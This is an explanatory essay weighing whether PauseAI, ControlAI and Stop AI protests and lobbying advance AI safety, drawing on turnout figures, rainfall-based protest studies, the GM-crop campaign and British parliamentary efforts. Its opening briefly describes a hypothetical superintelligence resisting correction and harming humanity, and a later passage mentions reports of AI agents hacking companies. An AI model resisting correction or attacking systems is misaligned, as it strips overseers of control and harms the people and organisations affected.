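# Do protests and grassroots campaigns help AI safety? The debate over PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI

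## Who are the campaigners, and how do they think protest will help?

PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI campaign to keep companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. No one has built such a system. The groups fear it because no one knows how to make an AI so much more capable than its makers reliably do what they want. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could resist correction and, in the worst case, wipe out humanity while pursuing them. Some people in the industry share this fear. According to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), campaigners gathered outside Downing Street in September 2026 after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic warned of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade.

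PauseAI wants states to agree on and jointly enforce a pause, meaning a halt on building more powerful general AI until developers can show that it is safe. The pause has to be international because a company or country that stopped alone would let its rivals take the lead. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* gives two routes to a pause. Governments could sign a treaty, as they did to ban blinding laser weapons and the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer. The halt could also come through the supply chain. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that train advanced AI, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so if any one of the three stopped, the industry would stop too.

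### The three groups

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) traces the name to an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that is now PauseAI's largest single funder. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, put total spending at under $600,000 over three years, across more than 15 countries. National chapters form a federation and receive seed funding from the central body, PauseAI Global. PauseAI US is a fully separate organisation outside the federation, led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare.

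PauseAI allows only lawful protest. Elmore told Goldman that the group also vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that nobody associates it with extreme views.

ControlAI focuses mainly on legislators, briefing them directly and helping citizens write to them. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, ControlAI's three-person team persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures.

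Two former PauseAI members founded Stop AI in 2024 after a quarrel over breaking the law, and the group has blockaded OpenAI's offices. "Stop the AI Race" is a separate campaign, though Stop AI joined one of its San Francisco protests in March 2026 (Goldman). In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) describes joining that campaign's July march in the same city because of its single demand, which was that the head of every major AI company commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same.

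### From a street protest to a treaty

A theory of change is a campaign's account of how it expects its actions to produce the result it wants. PauseAI's theory starts with the press, where even a small protest can get good coverage because the subject is fairly new. Coverage raises salience, which is how prominent an issue is in people's minds, whichever side they take. Once voters are thinking about an issue, the Overton window widens, meaning politicians can support a larger range of policies without seeming extreme. Officials who were already worried in private can then say so publicly, and after that they can regulate.

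One British PauseAI activist argued that protest helps mainly by making it easier for those private worriers to speak up. Plenty of people near power accept the danger but would lose social standing by admitting it, the activist said, and every article about a protest makes admitting it a little easier. The activist also said that politicians ask lobbyists why there are no protests if the issue is important. The activist conceded that this might not be the politicians' real reason for doing nothing, but said that holding the protests at least takes the excuse away. Da Rui and Fournes cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI's position at its conference in Brussels in February 2026 and asked for more public support. She is only one politician, though, and a politician risks nothing by asking for public support.

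PauseAI's documents contain two different explanations of why politicians don't act. According to its website, the core problem is that they lack information and haven't taken in the danger emotionally. Da Rui and Fournes instead imagine a legislator who hears an excellent briefing and more or less believes it, but does nothing because her constituents never write to her about AI and industry gives her plenty of reasons to wait. These explanations call for different protests. If politicians lack information, a protest needs to get the danger into the news, which thirty people with a good placard can do. But if the problem is too little pressure from voters, turnout matters more, and a protest of thirty may only show that few people care. Da Rui and Fournes take this second view. They call protests signalling devices, and borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly the idea that politicians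 respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

PauseAI argues that a treaty to pause AI would take more than large numbers of supporters. In its view, experts and leaders would also have to agree that a pause is the responsible course, and a technical framework would have to be ready to carry it out. It leaves most of that work to scientists and policy groups. Its own role would be to supply the public mandate, help build political will in several major powers, and maintain an organisation that can act when a sudden event briefly makes possible what wasn't possible before.

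Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, describes two ways the campaign might succeed in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026). In the first, 10,000 dedicated volunteers, 20 in each MP's constituency, lobby as relentlessly as the American sugar industry. In the second, protests keep doubling in size until an AI disaster short of extinction brings a million people to Westminster and the prime minister has to open negotiations. A commenter put the chance of the second scenario at 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance that the doubling would continue, a 10% chance that a large enough disaster would come in time, and a 10% chance that the government would act on the protest. Miller replied that the last two are linked, since a government is fairly likely to act once a disaster has happened, and he put the chance of the disaster at 30%. If "fairly likely" means 50%, the estimate rises to 7.5%. The fifteenfold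 difference comes entirely from guesses about a disaster and the government's response, neither of which PauseAI controls.

Miller also had far fewer volunteers than he wanted when he wrote. He could count on about 20 people to work more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would turn up fairly reliably when asked. He estimated a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 volunteers before AI transforms the world, or about 50% with a staff of ten.

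### Why Elmore and Miller chose this work

In 2023, Elmore based her case for protest on the animal movement. There the Humane League negotiates welfare reforms with food companies and also holds protests, while more radical activists might turn up at a farm at night with cameras. Companies are more willing to deal with the reformers because the alternative is worse. Elmore thought AI safety had developed only half of this system. Nearly everyone in it sought influence as an insider, through expert advice, private meetings and jobs in government or AI companies, without public pressure. She therefore thought one more campaigner outside would achieve more than one more adviser inside. She also thought that taking a job at an AI company confused the public, since most people would not expect someone to help build a thing they believed might kill everybody. Her largest worry was party politics.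 If Donald Trump took up the slogan "Pause AI", she thought, his opponents would immediately drop the idea. She saw little anyone could do to prevent this, and expected AI to become a partisan issue whether or not she campaigned.

Miller wrote in 2024 that protest needs neither new ideas, as technical research does, nor somebody's permission, as government policy does. He added that the public has to give up less than in climate campaigning, because nobody yet depends on a technology that does not exist, though he granted that people might be giving up large future benefits without noticing. In forum comments, he described the main purpose of the early protests as building momentum for a later moment, and he never claimed that they would change policy by themselves. He was frank that anyone who will march only beside well-informed people who agree with them will have to accept small marches.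 He took seriously the reply that a large movement which misunderstands the problem will sooner or later push for the wrong thing, but answered that "pause" is a big and stable enough target to survive a good deal of misunderstanding.

### The doubts they published

On 21 October 2023 PauseAI held protests in seven countries. To promote them, Miller, Elmore and Meindertsma (2023) published *The International PauseAI Protest: Activism under uncertainty*, which consists almost entirely of reasons why the protests might be a mistake.

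Some of the doubts concern the pause itself. Chips and training methods might keep improving during a halt, so that the first system trained afterwards leaps ahead with less warning than under steady progress. Specialists call this hardware overhang. Research on making AI safe might need access to more advanced AI, in which case the extra time from a halt would be wasted. Freely available models might make a halt unenforceable. The post answers only one of the seven questions in this part with confidence, concluding that the risk without a pause is too high to accept.

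Doubts about protesting are separate from doubts about the policy, because demanding a bad policy can still help (companies might try harder on safety) and demanding a good one can do harm. Protest might turn AI into a culture-war issue or use up goodwill that insiders need in companies and government. It might widen the Overton window, or it might make a pause look like something only radicals want. A mass movement might get its facts wrong. Other questions in the post are whether employers would refuse to hire people who had marched, and whether research shows that advocacy works at all. The post ends by noting that readers "will either attend the protest or not", so they have to choose even though it leaves nearly all of these questions open.

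### How many people turn up

Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he was one of two people at the first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Protests followed at Bletchley Park that autumn, during the British government's AI safety summit, and in eight cities around the world in May 2024. By early 2025, PauseAI UK's largest protest had still drawn fewer than 50 people. The commenter who questioned Miller's scenarios estimated that about 75 people came to a protest at DeepMind's office that June.

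On 28 February 2026 a march went from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 marchers and called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. Pull The Plug, a co-organiser that campaigns mostly on the present harms of AI, estimated 500. A volunteer for the climate group Extinction Rebellion UK remembered "thousands" in its *March Against the Machines* (2026). A commenter argued that only about half had come for PauseAI, which would make 150. Miller thought that a little low, since many people had come for both groups, but accepted that his own figure was highly uncertain because the crowd had grown too big for anyone to see it all at once. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI Global, presented the mixture as a strength. "We do not agree on everything," he told the crowd, in a speech that opens Transformer's *‘Scream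 if you want to move slower!’*.

The largest PauseAI event so far took place in London on 21 November 2026. According to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, PauseAI UK organised the march, and about 1,000 people, most of them young, walked from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to demand an international treaty. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the same number. Neither report cites a police count, so 1,000 is best read as an order of magnitude.

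Miller had estimated, very roughly, that attendance doubles every seven months. From 300 in February, that rate predicts about 700 in November, so the march was ahead of the trend. It also followed an unusual surge in September, when tens of thousands of people signed up within days, Foot reported, after news of AI agents hacking companies and the warnings about extinction. This fits Miller's belief that AI progress would draw more people to his campaign than anything else. It also makes turnout a poor measure of what the campaign achieves, because the news that draws people to a march also reaches politicians directly.

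Other groups now hold AI protests that are easy to mistake for PauseAI's. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covers a nationwide American protest on 20 October 2026 that called on Congress to regulate AI and included a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. On 5 December Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug led hundreds of people along nearly the same London route that PauseAI took two weeks before, but their complaints were different. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug objects to surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and the environmental damage from data centres, and asks for democratic oversight and regulation, but does not mention extinction or a pause.

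### Why so few?

Polls have shown wide agreement with PauseAI since its first year. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) summarised a British survey by ControlAI and YouGov in which 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, equivalent to more than thirty million adults. But agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and a poll like this is little guide to how much people think about the issue, which is what leads them to spend a Saturday protesting.

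Da Rui and Fournes blame fatalism, arguing that people who think nobody can stop AI see no point in trying, and that their inaction makes the belief come true. Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign for PauseAI in Germany, describes a more ordinary attitude in Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). As a student, he thought superintelligence was possible but at least 50 years away, and assumed other people would deal with the problem if anyone were foolish enough to build it. Someone with that view can still sincerely tell a pollster that they want a ban.

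Talk of extinction may put people off. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that it persuades parliamentarians but is the wrong way to get the public to organise, and that campaigners should start from what people already care about. Miller agrees that most people worry more about their jobs, and PauseAI UK presents job losses as a stepping stone towards the larger danger.

There is also some evidence that turnout depends on how much time goes into organising. PauseAI UK's protest in February 2025 was unusually small, and Miller said this was because he had been busy and put far less work into it. He says attendance always tracks the hours spent organising. For most of its history, the British group has had very little time for this work. Miller largely ran it by himself until 2025, and its staff and activities cost around £100,000 a year in early 2026.

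## What does research on past protests show?

No published study appears to have measured how AI protests affect public opinion, votes or policy, so the best evidence comes from protests for other causes. The closest project on AI is *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, by the social movement research group Social Change Lab, but it tests messages rather than protests.

AI protests would be hard to study with the best methods, which need crowds in hundreds of places at once. PauseAI's largest march took place in a single city, and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen people at another campaign's rally that September. Social Change Lab, writing in Waging Nonviolence (2025), described resistance to AI as scattered and local, with nothing yet like the climate movement.

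### Using rain to find causes

Marches often draw many people in places where the cause was already gaining support. If those places later vote for it, the march may not have caused the result. So when the writer Michael Dickens reviewed the research in 2025, he relied only on natural experiments, which use a chance event to separate cause from correlation. He found five, all American. Dickens had donated to PauseAI US the year before, and admitted that he would prefer to find that protests work.

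In most of these studies, the chance event is rain, which keeps some people at home. Some counties are always wetter than others, so researchers compare the day's rainfall with what is normal for that place and date. The difference is close to random, so counties that were wetter than normal should otherwise be like those that were drier. If the drier counties, where more people marched, later vote differently, the marches are the likely reason.

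Madestam and colleagues (2013) used this method to study the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held on 15 April 2009. Republicans later received fewer votes in places where it had rained that day, a difference equal to about 1% of the population. Democrats did not gain votes in those places, which suggests that the rallies got sympathisers to the polls without changing anyone's mind.

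Using rain to estimate the effect of protests can also give misleading results. Neighbouring counties share their weather, so 2,758 counties provide far fewer than 2,758 separate tests, and a chance pattern can look like a real effect. To check for this, researchers run a placebo test, repeating the calculation with rain from days when nobody protested, which should show no effect. Madestam and colleagues tried 627 other dates, and almost none produced an effect as large as the one for the day of the rallies.

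Klein Teeselink and Melios's study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed this test. They tried nine placebo periods, and in six of them rain seemed to predict the presidential election. Rain in the fortnight around 29 April had nearly as large an effect as rain during the protests, which began a month later. They suggested that a wet April often comes before a wet June, so the April result reflected the effect of June's rain. Dickens thought this explanation was possible but wasn't confident enough in it to count the study.

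Hungerman and Moorthy's study of the first Earth Day, in 1970, found that counties where it rained that day had more birth defects in the 1980s, perhaps because smaller demonstrations led to weaker demands for clean air and water. Rain on other days made no difference. This is the only one of the five studies to find an effect on people's health, though of the five pollutants it examined, only carbon monoxide clearly changed. The effect on attitudes was clear only among people who had been under 20 at the time. Waiting for young people to grow up would take too long for campaigners who expect superintelligence within years.

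### How many votes is a protester worth?

Dickens could combine only two studies to estimate the effect of each additional protester: the Tea Party study and one by Larreboure and González on the 2017 Women's March and votes for female candidates the following year. The combined estimate is that when an extra 1% of the population protests, the favoured candidates' vote share rises by 11.95 percentage points. The standard error is 4.00, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 20.

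Even that range is probably too narrow. Rain did not predict attendance at the Women's March, so Larreboure and González had an algorithm choose a mixture of weather measures that did, and Dickens was wary of the added complexity. His decision to leave out Black Lives Matter also raised the average, which would have been 7.89 with the study's main estimate included. (An alternative estimate from the same study, which does not try to isolate local effects, brings the average back to 11.89.)

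Another problem is that researchers who find no effect often don't publish. To see how much this could matter, Dickens added a hypothetical study for each real one, equally precise but with an effect of zero. The average fell to 6.43, with a p-value of 0.11, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about one time in nine even if protests had no effect. He intended this as a harsh test, and nobody knows whether unpublished studies like these exist.

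Violence seems to have the opposite effect. Wasow (2020) used rainfall to study violent protests in the 1960s and found that they reduced Democratic support among white voters by 5.56 points. He also found that peaceful civil rights protests helped, but he had no natural experiment to support that result, so Dickens set it aside. When peaceful and violent protests are combined, the average effect is no longer statistically significant. The case for protest therefore depends on treating them separately, which is reasonable for PauseAI because it allows only lawful protest.

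Dickens was 90% confident that protests work in some contexts, and about 75% confident in his own calculation. Elmore replied that she would barely have changed her mind if the studies had found no effect or a huge one. She sees protests as a form of persuasion and a way to show commitment, and compared asking whether they work to asking whether persuasive writing works. She is right that a small protest can do useful things that don't show up in election results, such as recruiting the next organiser. But if no result could change her mind much, favourable results can't add much support to her argument.

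Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that protests gain many votes for the number of people who take part. The Tea Party estimate is 12.59 votes per protester. At that rate, a London march of 1,000 people would move about 12,600 votes, an average of about 19 in each of Britain's 650 constituencies. The Women's March estimate is about three votes per protester, which would be about 3,000 votes for a march of the same size.

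There are several reasons not to apply either figure to PauseAI. The studies compared counties, so they needed protests that were enormous and took place all over the United States. The protesters' demands were also fairly close to mainstream opinion, and Dickens notes that a more radical demand might be more likely to backfire. Most importantly, the studies behind these figures measured votes. Someone persuaded by a Tea Party rally could vote Republican, while PauseAI's supporters first have to find a candidate who wants a pause.

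### Fourteen movements compared

Academics tend to study well-remembered protests. To avoid this, the economists Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, started from a database of 110,000 protests and similar events between 2017 and 2022. They selected 14 large waves, on subjects including guns, immigration, climate and race, and matched them with tweets, Google searches and surveys.

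The researchers first compared the whole country before and after each wave of protests began. This comparison includes people who saw a march only on the news, but it mixes the effect of the protests with the effect of whatever set them off, such as the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. They therefore repeated the analysis for marches that organisers had planned months ahead. They also compared counties that had protests with counties that didn't, which accounts for national events but misses the effect of national news coverage of the protests.

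Protests reliably got attention, but not for long. Tweets about the protesters' issue jumped on the first day and returned to normal about ten days later, and searches followed a similar pattern. In a monthly Gallup poll, more people named the issue as one of the country's most important problems, and the increase took three or four months to fade. For the planned marches, the increase was only a third as large and lasted a month.

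Gethin and Pons found that most of the movements had close to zero effect on policy views and voting intentions, with small margins of error. Black Lives Matter was the exception, although its results depended partly on the method. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the 2017 Women's March drew more than four million people and had no consistent effect on attitudes.

This is a problem for PauseAI's theory of change, which relies on salience, because protests mostly raise salience for only a couple of weeks. PauseAI can reply that polls already show majorities on its side, so it only needs to make people care more, not change their views. But its marches are planned in advance, like the ones that did least to make people care. Black Lives Matter is more encouraging for Miller's hope that a disaster will bring a million people to Westminster, since it combined a shocking event with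 mass protest. It is hard to tell how much of the change in opinion came from the protests and how much from the killing itself.

The study also includes real null results like the ones Dickens had to invent, which makes his lower estimate more believable than his higher one. Still, the two bodies of research don't directly contradict each other, because Larreboure and González counted votes for women, while Gethin and Pons looked mainly at opinions and voting intentions. Surveys taken within weeks or months could also miss a slow change like the one after Earth Day.

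The evidence that protests change policy is even weaker. In 2022, James Özden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab reviewed the research and had medium confidence that protest movements can shift votes by 2–5%. They had low confidence that protests can change policy, where findings were mixed, or policymakers' beliefs, which hardly anyone had studied. A critic objected that they graded each claim by the number of studies supporting it, which could make a useless tactic look effective if enough people studied it. Özden answered that they had also looked for studies with negative results. He acknowledged that there was almost no research on small protests, the kind PauseAI has mostly held.

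The current version of Gethin and Pons's study, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, also covers legislation. It finds minimal effects on election results and lawmaking, again except for Black Lives Matter, which increased legislative activity on race. Gethin and Pons suggest that protest which breaks the rules achieves more than orderly marching, but their evidence for this comes from a single movement. They also find that protests generally cause no political backlash unless they turn violent. Vandeweerdt's study in Britain, *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, showed people news stories about disruptive protests, and its preliminary results also give little sign of a general backlash. PauseAI's organisers worried in 2023 that marching might harm their cause, but this research suggests that a lawful march is more likely to have no lasting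 effect.

### Could AI go the way of GM crops?

Averages across many movements can hide rare successes, and a campaign to stop a technology may need to succeed only once. In 2023, Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had joined several AI protests, looked for precedents. He spent 70 to 80 hours studying the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops and surveyed six historians about it.

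In the mid-1980s, few Europeans had heard of GM technology. The first GM crops arrived in Europe in 1996, in the same month as a scare over mad cow disease, and news of the cloning of Dolly the sheep followed in early 1997. Newspapers became more hostile to GM food and activists stepped up their protests, although neither the disease nor the cloning had anything to do with it. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and supermarkets took GM ingredients off their shelves. In 1999 five countries refused to approve any more GM crops, which halted new approvals across the EU for several years. By 2018, European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

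Harrison thought AI was similar in several ways. Powerful companies were selling a new and profitable technology, the public was uneasy, and no disaster had yet shown what harm it could do. He also found no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in the European campaign, only small stunts that got a lot of coverage, much as a small protest did when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in London in May 2023.

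He estimated that protest had raised the chance of the European halt by 30 to 50 percentage points. In a second study, of other technologies, he put its contribution to Germany's closure of its nuclear plants at 10 to 30 points. These are educated guesses, and he spent only a few hours on each case in the second study. A commenter also noticed that he had at first defined influence as though protest had made success certain. Because he looked for technologies that people had managed to restrain, his cases show that protest can contribute to restraint but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

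Harrison thought that AI protesters most lacked political allies. Opponents of GM crops had sympathisers in government, including Green parties, while no party in power wanted to pause AI. He thought this outweighed all his reasons for optimism.

The gap has narrowed since then. More than a hundred British parliamentarians have backed ControlAI's campaign. In the United States, *How AI Backlash Became Electoral Politics* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) describes protests against data centres reshaping elections, and *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) reports that midterm candidates were following voters' lead on the issue. A candidate who opposes a local data centre may have no interest in an international treaty. But the campaign against GM crops also brought together farmers, consumer groups and churches with different motives, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become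 a mass movement?* credits the climate movement's success partly to a similar mixture.

A commenter objected that none of the technologies Harrison discussed had defenders as rich as AI's or mattered as much to competing states. Harrison replied that Germany had closed its nuclear reactors even though a 2010 decision to extend their lives was worth around €73 billion to energy companies, but he conceded that AI was more strategically important. He had also estimated that AI companies were spending less on lobbying than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s. That comparison is out of date because AI companies and investors set up political funds in 2025 to support friendly candidates.

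The two campaigns need different things, and that may matter more than the money. A European government could keep GM crops out of its own fields whatever the Americans planted, and each national ban put pressure on the rest of the EU. A country that stops building advanced AI is still exposed to the risks if another country continues. Harrison asked only whether the United States might pause alone for a while, which he thought possible because of its control over chips. PauseAI wants an agreement that also binds America's rivals.

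Another commenter pointed out that most plant scientists consider Europe's restrictions a mistake, and Harrison agreed that Europe had over-regulated. If protests did bring about the restrictions, the protesters succeeded without being right about the danger. That would be some evidence that protest can stop a profitable technology, but it would also support the organisers' own worry that a mass movement might get its facts wrong.

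## Do public campaigns achieve more than quiet lobbying?

Insider lobbying has already changed policy in the United States, Britain and the EU. Transformer credits it with the transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that hired leading researchers from AI companies to test new models and inspired similar institutes in other countries. Safety advocates inside regulatory bodies also pushed for parts of the EU's 2024 AI Act, including requirements for transparency and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

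Campaigners reply that these gains are fragile without public backing. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. Few voters had asked for either measure, so politicians risked little by weakening or scrapping them. Insiders also have richer opponents than they used to. Leading the Future, a network of new political funds backed by the AI industry, started with more than $100 million.

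The British institute has lasted, though. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, and a later Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, relied on it when he told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that humans must stay in control of AI. In the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham quotes a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He says he intervened because of the institute and his conversations with the heads of AI companies and other leaders. PauseAI's largest march had ended outside his office nine days earlier. A prime minister has good reason to cite experts rather than protesters even if the protests influenced him, but his account is still the best recent evidence for the insiders' approach.

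### ControlAI's middle course

ControlAI lobbies politicians directly, as insiders do, but it speaks bluntly about extinction and asks them to respond publicly. Under what it calls the Direct Institutional Plan, staff write to politicians they have never met, brief those who agree to a meeting, and ask them to sign a statement. They then encourage the signers to speak out, hold debates and propose laws. Andrea (2026), ControlAI's founder, argues that governments will accept the burdens of preventing superintelligence only if they understand the danger, and that most politicians have never heard of it.

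According to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, ControlAI began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026, 125 British parliamentarians had signed in support of its campaign, and only about three of its staff worked on recruiting them. Of the politicians ControlAI met who did not already support the campaign, about half signed afterwards. At that rate, the 160 or so meetings would yield about 78 signatures, so several dozen of the 125 probably signed by email or before their meeting.

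Signers agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. They don't have to support a ban or a pause.

ControlAI traces only 5 to 10 signatures to the more than 10,000 emails its British subscribers sent. The emails may also have helped in less direct ways, such as by making an MP readier to accept a meeting. Still, ControlAI's success in Britain is mainly evidence for lobbying. It differs from most insiders in its frankness rather than in the number of voters behind it.

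The assessment concludes that ControlAI ran one of the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British politics. However, its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They disclose this and say ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft.

ControlAI's own figures make the speed of its recruitment look less exceptional. The 125 lawmakers it signed up include 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 are split about evenly between the Commons and the Lords. That leaves about 46 MPs, or some 35 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, signed up MPs at about the same rate, with 192 in five and a half years. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about one year. ControlAI recruited peers at more than three times Zero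 Hour's rate, but peers never face an election, so supporting a new cause is less risky for them.

lgonza and the co-author reply that ControlAI's issue was new. Zero Hour started after Parliament had already passed a Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, a poll showing 61% support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. This is a reasonable defence, and three people matching Zero Hour's pace on an unfamiliar subject is a good result. Novelty can also make a signature cheaper, however. In 2011, 81 Conservative MPs had to defy their party to vote for a referendum, while an MP who signs ControlAI's statement seldom has a party line to break.

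ControlAI also spends most of its effort on people who don't make government policy. According to the assessment, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Support from backbenchers may eventually force ministers to listen, but only if it leads to action in Parliament.

### What have the signatures produced?

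ControlAI's first results were two debates in the House of Lords, which put the argument on the record but were not binding. In one Lords debate, on 8 January 2026, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings.

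PauseAI does similar work on a smaller scale. Parallel Parliament (2025) records that the MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for helping to prepare it. Protesters and lobbyists therefore differ partly in what they emphasize.

In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel went further and proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from three parties sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale failure of critical infrastructure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment could also put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. The bill was still not law at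 the end of November, when the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promised to pass it. That announcement describes tougher security rules, faster reporting of attacks and larger fines, but no power to shut AI down.

Sobel introduced a much more ambitious measure on 8 September, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual MPs, rather than the government, very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Sobel wrote that the bill would nonetheless "compel the government to reckon with the threats".

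Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. More than 70 is a substantial number of supporters for an outright ban, given that 93 members of the two Houses had signed ControlAI's milder statement by May. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government still refused to back the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November.

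By December the government had decided instead to seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". Under its four principles, humans would keep control of AI, developers would disclose risks, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve good purposes.

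The September letter had asked Burnham for the ban and for an international agreement sought through the G20. He is pursuing an agreement, but not the ban. The campaigners can't confidently take credit even for that, because AI companies, the institute and a parliamentary committee were pressing him over the same weeks. ControlAI has clearly got draft laws into Parliament and won a sizeable group of supporters there, but no British law has yet changed as a result.

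ControlAI is now trying the same method elsewhere. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, which led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices, using the equivalent of just over one full-time employee.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that trying to create mass pressure would do more harm than good. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, he argued that the case for extinction risk is too complicated to draw large crowds, so organisers would have to recruit people angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies. Those grievances are easier to campaign on and would gradually take over the movement. He called this capture, and thought it especially likely before the 2028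 American presidential election, which he expected to be populist.

He also thought a movement would demand the wrong policies. People join to win something specific and feel betrayed when leaders change the demand, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. He argued that if a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around a fixed limit on computing power, its demand would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. So politicians could satisfy a vague demand for "regulation" with a law that did nothing about the main danger.

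Much of this depends on whether a pause is the right policy. If safety requires a series of technical rules, a movement that can't change its demands is a liability. As Miller argued, PauseAI's single demand is more stable than a series of rules. Leicht's own example, the campaign to leave the EU, shows that a single demand can unite people with different motives. He thought AI safety had no goal that large, which was true of the groups asking for transparency rules, but PauseAI had one in the pause.

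Leicht also worried about credibility. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because conservative voters objected. Leicht thought those objections were influential because they looked spontaneous. If safety groups had organised them, the other side could have dismissed them as astroturfing, a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one. Politicians would then doubt genuine opposition too. He also expected experts to lose credibility by being associated with fringe protesters.

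The same vote counts against the view that quiet expertise is enough, since public feeling persuaded the senators. Leicht accepted this. He objected to manufacturing a movement, not to citizens having views. He recommended narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, modelled on Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual abuse images of children. Similar groups could represent workers or artists without having to call themselves AI safety groups.

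### What makes people act?

Message tests support Leicht's starting point. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, testing 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, children second and extinction last, with inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction in between.

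The survey measured which messages people preferred but didn't track what they did afterwards. Because respondents always had to choose a worst message, a low rank shows only that other subjects appealed more, and people may still care about extinction. A message that ranks highly may not lead people to protest. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

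A British experiment came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to consider different harms from AI, then asked how willing they were to do something about them. Extinction was again the least effective, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The result is fairly convincing because two studies found it in different countries using different methods, although saying in a survey that you would act is much easier than turning up.

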